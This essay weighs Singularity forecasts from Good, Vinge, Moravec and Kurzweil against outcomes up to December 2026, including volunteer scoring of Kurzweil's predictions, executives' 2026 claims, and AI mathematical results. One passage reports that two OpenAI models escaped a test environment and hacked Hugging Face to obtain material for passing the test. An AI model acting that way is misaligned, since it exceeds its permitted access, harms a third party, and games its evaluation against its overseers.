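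In a later study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues again found expert judgement of AI dates poor, and considered explicit models better. That favours Kurzweil's method over a hunch, because critics can look for wrong assumptions in a model.

### Who changes their mind?

Douglas Hofstadter is the best-known sceptic to change his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, which Deep Blue disproved. In 2008 he told *IEEE Spectrum* that he doubted the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence were far more complex than believers thought. As late as 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, a leading language model, was clueless because it gave confident answers to nonsensical questions. But in a 2023 interview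 he said that the progress of language models had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

Wishful thinking can't explain this change, because Hofstadter dreaded the conclusion and had spent decades defending a different view of the mind. His new opinion is better evidence than the opinion of someone who had always hoped for the Singularity. However, he is only one person, and fear can distort judgement just as hope can. What he had seen also gave him more reason to expect machines to match people than to expect runaway self-improvement.

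Kurzweil expected models of the brain to supply the software for advanced AI. Engineers built advanced AI without them, but he has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045, so the dates probably never depended much on that expectation. This does not make them an article of faith, since he also had the hardware trends, but it suggests that he held the conclusion more firmly than some of his reasons for it.

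Sceptics can be just as stubborn. Vinge complained that people call a milestone trivial only after a machine has reached it. On a religious magazine's website, First Things' *singularity watch* (2008) approvingly quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* writer on Kurzweil's claim that some people alive today will live indefinitely. The writer asked why a mere journalist should question it and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He went on to criticise Kurzweil's reasoning, but that answer rests only on shared conviction. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet and that the figure is still rising, though they add that Modis never meant his prediction to be strictly scientific.

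*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in a large survey of experts was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The respondents were evidently paying attention to new systems, but a forecast that moves so far in a year can't have had a very firm basis.

Surveys can also make an old belief appear to have independent support. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date and relied on surveys instead. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people invited to take the surveys responded, and that about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Many respondents may have got their expectations from the Singularity movement.

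### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think that much of the dispute is about how technology changes over history rather than AI itself. They call people who expect AI to transform society *transformationalists* and their opponents *skeptics*, and divide each camp by how much people think anyone can know. Kurzweil treats the transformation as inevitable, while Bostrom treats it as likely. Among the skeptics, Modis makes his own long-range forecasts using different curves. The philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu distrust such forecasts altogether, and Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

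The camps disagree about three questions:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it if it did?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast, and how much of the past should they use?
- Will innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold progress back?

On the last question, progress accelerates if innovations outpace bottlenecks, stays steady if they keep pace, and stagnates if they fall behind. Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions.

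This is too strong as a general rule. A machine that designs better chips has shown that it can do the work, whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Economists can also measure whether new ideas are getting harder to find. But their figures come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and no current experiment can show how this will change over decades once machines do most of it. Anyone who forecasts that far ahead has to decide which parts of the past the future will resemble, and people with the same data can reasonably disagree.

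Calling the Singularity inevitable requires certainty about all three questions, a certainty that Fisher and Severini compare to faith in technology. Believing only that it has a fair chance of happening requires much less. Skeptics who refuse to look more than ten years ahead don't need that certainty either, but their refusal gives no reason to expect that nothing unusual will happen after those ten years.

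## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Forecasts of computing power have been more accurate than forecasts of how people would use it. Good's date passed in 2000, but Vinge's deadline is 2030 and Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045, so the most important predictions can't be judged yet. In 2026 several technology executives said the Singularity had already begun. AI's recent results in mathematics are the best evidence for that claim, but they fall short of what Good and Vinge described.

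| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1988 | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines with a brain's computing power | 2020s | Right, on his estimate of the brain |
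| Kurzweil | 1999 | 147 predictions about technology and society | 2009 | 86% right by his count, 42% by volunteers' |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 105 more | 2019 | 24% right by volunteers' count |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built within 35 years, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. But it was a big miss, because 61 years have now passed without it.

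Vinge first wrote that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023. He then made the claim more specific because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

Moravec's 1978 article suggested that machines might match people "perhaps by the next decade". In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he admitted that this prediction had depended on someone spending billions of dollars on what might be a single humanlike machine. Researchers were instead moving from shared mainframes to workstations and then personal computers, so each had less computing power even as computing got cheaper. In *Mind Children* (1988), he therefore postponed the date by 40 years.

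The same book estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations a second, and that such a machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Computers reached both prices early. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for some $5 million in 2003, and Sony's $500 PlayStation 5 matched that speed in 2020. Moravec later raised his estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025 does about 100 trillion operations a second. It cost $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

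Neither the console nor the graphics card can do what a person can, and the leading AI systems run in large data centres. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but computing power alone did not produce the machine he predicted. His supervisor at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that AI just needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The history since then favours Moravec, because neural networks that had done poorly for decades began to work well once computers were fast enough, though better methods helped too.

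### Kurzweil's score for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct.

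Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied AI forecasts with Sotala, wanted a more independent score, so he asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the full list in a different random order. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They rated statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and made 531 ratings. One volunteer rated all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the ratings, but weighting each volunteer equally made very little difference to the result.

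A second group used Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good causes. They could choose which statements to rate, so their result is less reliable. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers and about 3,100 ratings.

| Who marked | Predictions for | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
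| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Lateness explains little of the gap between the scores, though Kurzweil complained that critics marked him wrong for being a year or two late. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009, and he called this "essentially correct" because IBM was due to start up a machine that fast in 2012. His "essentially correct" group adds only 8 percentage points, and Armstrong also allowed him two extra years by counting anything that had come true by 2011.

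Most of the gap comes from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct, counting cameras and music players as computers. He counted the printer on the desk toward his claim that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

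Armstrong told his volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* reprints his instructions. The volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a prediction, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. For example, a jacket with a lot of pockets would have been little use to someone who had invested in computerised clothing in 1999.

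The volunteers may have been too harsh in places, since some probably didn't know about new products that Kurzweil followed closely. They also had less at stake than Kurzweil, whose businesses, as IEEE Spectrum points out, depend on people trusting his vision.

None of these scores measures skill, because some predictions were much easier than others. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that most local roads would stay the same.

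Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia much more strictly and found only 7% accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil was about average for a group that did badly. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about an industry he knew well, scored 50%. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting nearly everything to grow exponentially and by rounding figures up to fit.

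### Why did 2019 go worse?

Armstrong's volunteers agreed unanimously on five of the predictions for 2019, marking them all false. These five concerned virtual reality or projected images, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional pictures and a fully convincing sense of touch. The volunteers gave their highest marks to the prediction that there would still be a human underclass, followed by one that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption.

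Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware. He expected neural networks to be in wide use, and speech recognition and machine translation to be good enough for everyday conversation, when many experts would have doubted it. But he also expected carbon nanotubes to have become a common material for circuits. Two more predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 and came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic, so they are poor evidence for his method.

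Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he then put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 did 13 trillion in standard arithmetic, about 1,500 times too few. (Moravec's similar forecast succeeded because he thought a brain needed 200 times less computing power.) Closing that gap takes between ten and eleven doublings. At the pace Epoch AI measured, one doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to meet Kurzweil's estimate in about 2045, the year in which he expects the Singularity. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI chips use would bring the date forward by several years.

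Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years early. Others thought events take twice as long as he expects. The first rule would move the Singularity to 2055, and the second, counting from his 2005 book, would move it to 2085. Two sets of predictions are too few to tell which rule is better, or whether either one works.

Kurzweil's dates for longer lives have slipped. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this in 2029. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that the date is now 2032, when Kurzweil will be 84, and that scientists are far from convinced. Kurzweil also wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu found that the American figure was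 only about 0.2 years.

### A bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's next deadline is the end of 2029. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then.

Machines have already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 failed without the persona, and that in other short tests, experienced judges were better at spotting machines.

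The bet uses a harder test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules, and the prediction-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes some of them. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. In two hours, a judge can return to earlier topics and look for contradictions. Even so, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in September 2025, and AI has improved a lot since.

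Kurzweil has said he would consider his prediction essentially correct even if he narrowly lost his bet with Kapor. In his film, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money in that case, but Kurzweil argues that Kapor's real view was that the prediction was wrong by centuries.

The test has also become a poor sign of how close the Singularity is. If a machine proved a famous theorem during the interview, the interviewer would know at once that it wasn't human, so a machine has to hide its greatest abilities to pass.

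### Vinge's warning signs

Vinge's 1993 essay listed changes that people would notice as the Singularity approached, and several have appeared. He expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace, and a payment company now mentions it in a letter to investors. He knew comic-book writers who worried about how to create spectacular effects once technology could produce anything visible, and image and video generators have made such effects easy to produce. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work. Clark reports in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (*Import AI*, October 2026) that researchers at Anthropic now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

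Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s, as Vinge had said it would if no Singularity was coming.

But Vinge also wrote that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true, and they have not. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%, down from 7.0% in the month Vinge presented his essay. Hiring has stalled, however, and the number of jobs fell slightly in November.

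ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

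The layoff count is a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing it. Vinge's wording also allows for a slower change, since he thought truly productive work would be done by an ever smaller elite. Unemployment could stay low for some time while that happened if other people moved into worse jobs.

### "We have entered the singularity"

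Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that humanity was already "past the event horizon". But he expected the transformation to be gradual, with people soon treating each new ability as routine.

Others followed in 2026, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" and repeated the claim on X in July, in response to a post about recent advances. He did not define the term either time. Musk founded the AI company xAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink, so he would benefit if people believed that AI was about to surpass them and that they needed to merge with it.

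Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payment company Stripe, told its investors in an August letter that the world had entered the Singularity "as of January 1st". They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was that sign-ups to Stripe had risen by 50% in a year, the largest jump in its history, and that the typical new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. Stripe earns money when new businesses do well, so the founders and investors benefit from this growth.

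Independent figures support a smaller version of the Collisons' claim. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed US Census data and found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms hardly changed. AI agents probably let one person run a business that once needed several. But a rise of this size could also result from a useful new accounting program, and it does not require anything smarter than a person.

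In a lecture on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the Singularity had begun. He defined it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said there was now convincing evidence for it. He cited AI's work on famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely. He hoped that AI would reverse a long decline in how much each researcher discovers.

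These examples show that AI can do some research at the frontier, but not yet that science as a whole has sped up. Clark's definition requires that broader speed-up, which he placed in the future. He openly described himself as both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people causing it. Anthropic gains customers and investors if his audience believes him, though he also warned of "potentially great peril".

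Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He was predicting that the Singularity is close, not claiming that it has happened. He has much the same commercial interest as Clark.

Altman was more definite in a podcast released in late July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, describing it as the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch but didn't take very seriously. A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them pass the test. Altman expected the Singularity to be "hugely positive" and called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying".

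Then, in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he now meant a more drastic change, in which models become much smarter than people and might design nanobots or a space elevator. He wanted governments to limit how far models could get ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". OpenAI would have to obey such limits, so his call for them was less obviously in its interest than his optimism in July, although rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

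Altman placed the Singularity in the past in 2025, in the present in July 2026 and in the future in December. He may have used the word first for a gradual change that is under way and then for a sharper one that may follow. Either way, a claim that the Singularity has arrived means little unless the speaker says what would show that it hasn't.

### Mathematics as evidence

In October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical papers online, all written by a model it had not released. Kahn reports that the papers addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Some mathematicians grieved for the discoveries that people would no longer make. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes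 a computer-checked version of the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The problem had been open since 1859.

A smaller example from the summer shows what kind of ability this takes. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as

(x, y) → (x, y + x²).

A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and another map of the same kind undoes it:

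(x, y) → (x, y − x²).

The conjecture said that this is always possible if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1939. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

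This is much stronger evidence than Stripe's sales. The best human mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so the machines could not have copied the answers. Whether a proof is correct also doesn't depend on what the company publishing it has to gain. The volume of work fits Clark's definition too, since people may need months or years to work through OpenAI's papers.

However, mathematics is unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof in hours and nobody has to grow cells or build a factory first. Altman said that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are scarce. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to create a drug for a lung disease, but it still has to test the drug in people. It gave the drug to the first patient in a new trial in September, and the trial is due to take 52 weeks.

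Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a sudden takeoff is close, because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world all limit it. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said the Hugging Face break-in was not proof of a Singularity. He thought a Singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. OpenAI's models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and the company could shut them down.

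Jackson is right about the break-in, but his test is stricter than Good's or Vinge's. A machine could outthink every human scientist while working only on problems that people had chosen, and Good's intelligence explosion would still follow if one of those problems was to design a better machine.

### Is any sense of the word met?

The executives who point to faster change mostly use the accelerating change sense. Its modest claim, that progress is speeding up, is true of AI in 2026, but it was also true of computing in 1990. A smooth curve has no starting point, so someone who says we are in the early stages of one can hardly be wrong. Kurzweil, who did most to popularise this sense, doesn't think the Singularity has arrived. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported in September 2026 that he stands by his dates of 2029 and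 2045. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to a company that works on links between brains and computers, so he too has an interest in the merger he predicts.

The Singularity has not happened in the event horizon sense, in which the future becomes unpredictable. Mathematics may have become unpredictable, since hardly anyone can now say which problem will be solved next. But chess passed a similar point when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and people could still predict most other things. Altman's call for limits to keep the future predictable makes sense only if humanity has not yet crossed the horizon.

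The Singularity, in the sense of an intelligence explosion, depends on AI improving AI without waiting for people, and the evidence that AI can supply the new ideas is weak. In December, Altman, who can see OpenAI's unreleased models, described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people had not yet pushed. He was not very confident that they could push it without something going wrong for them.
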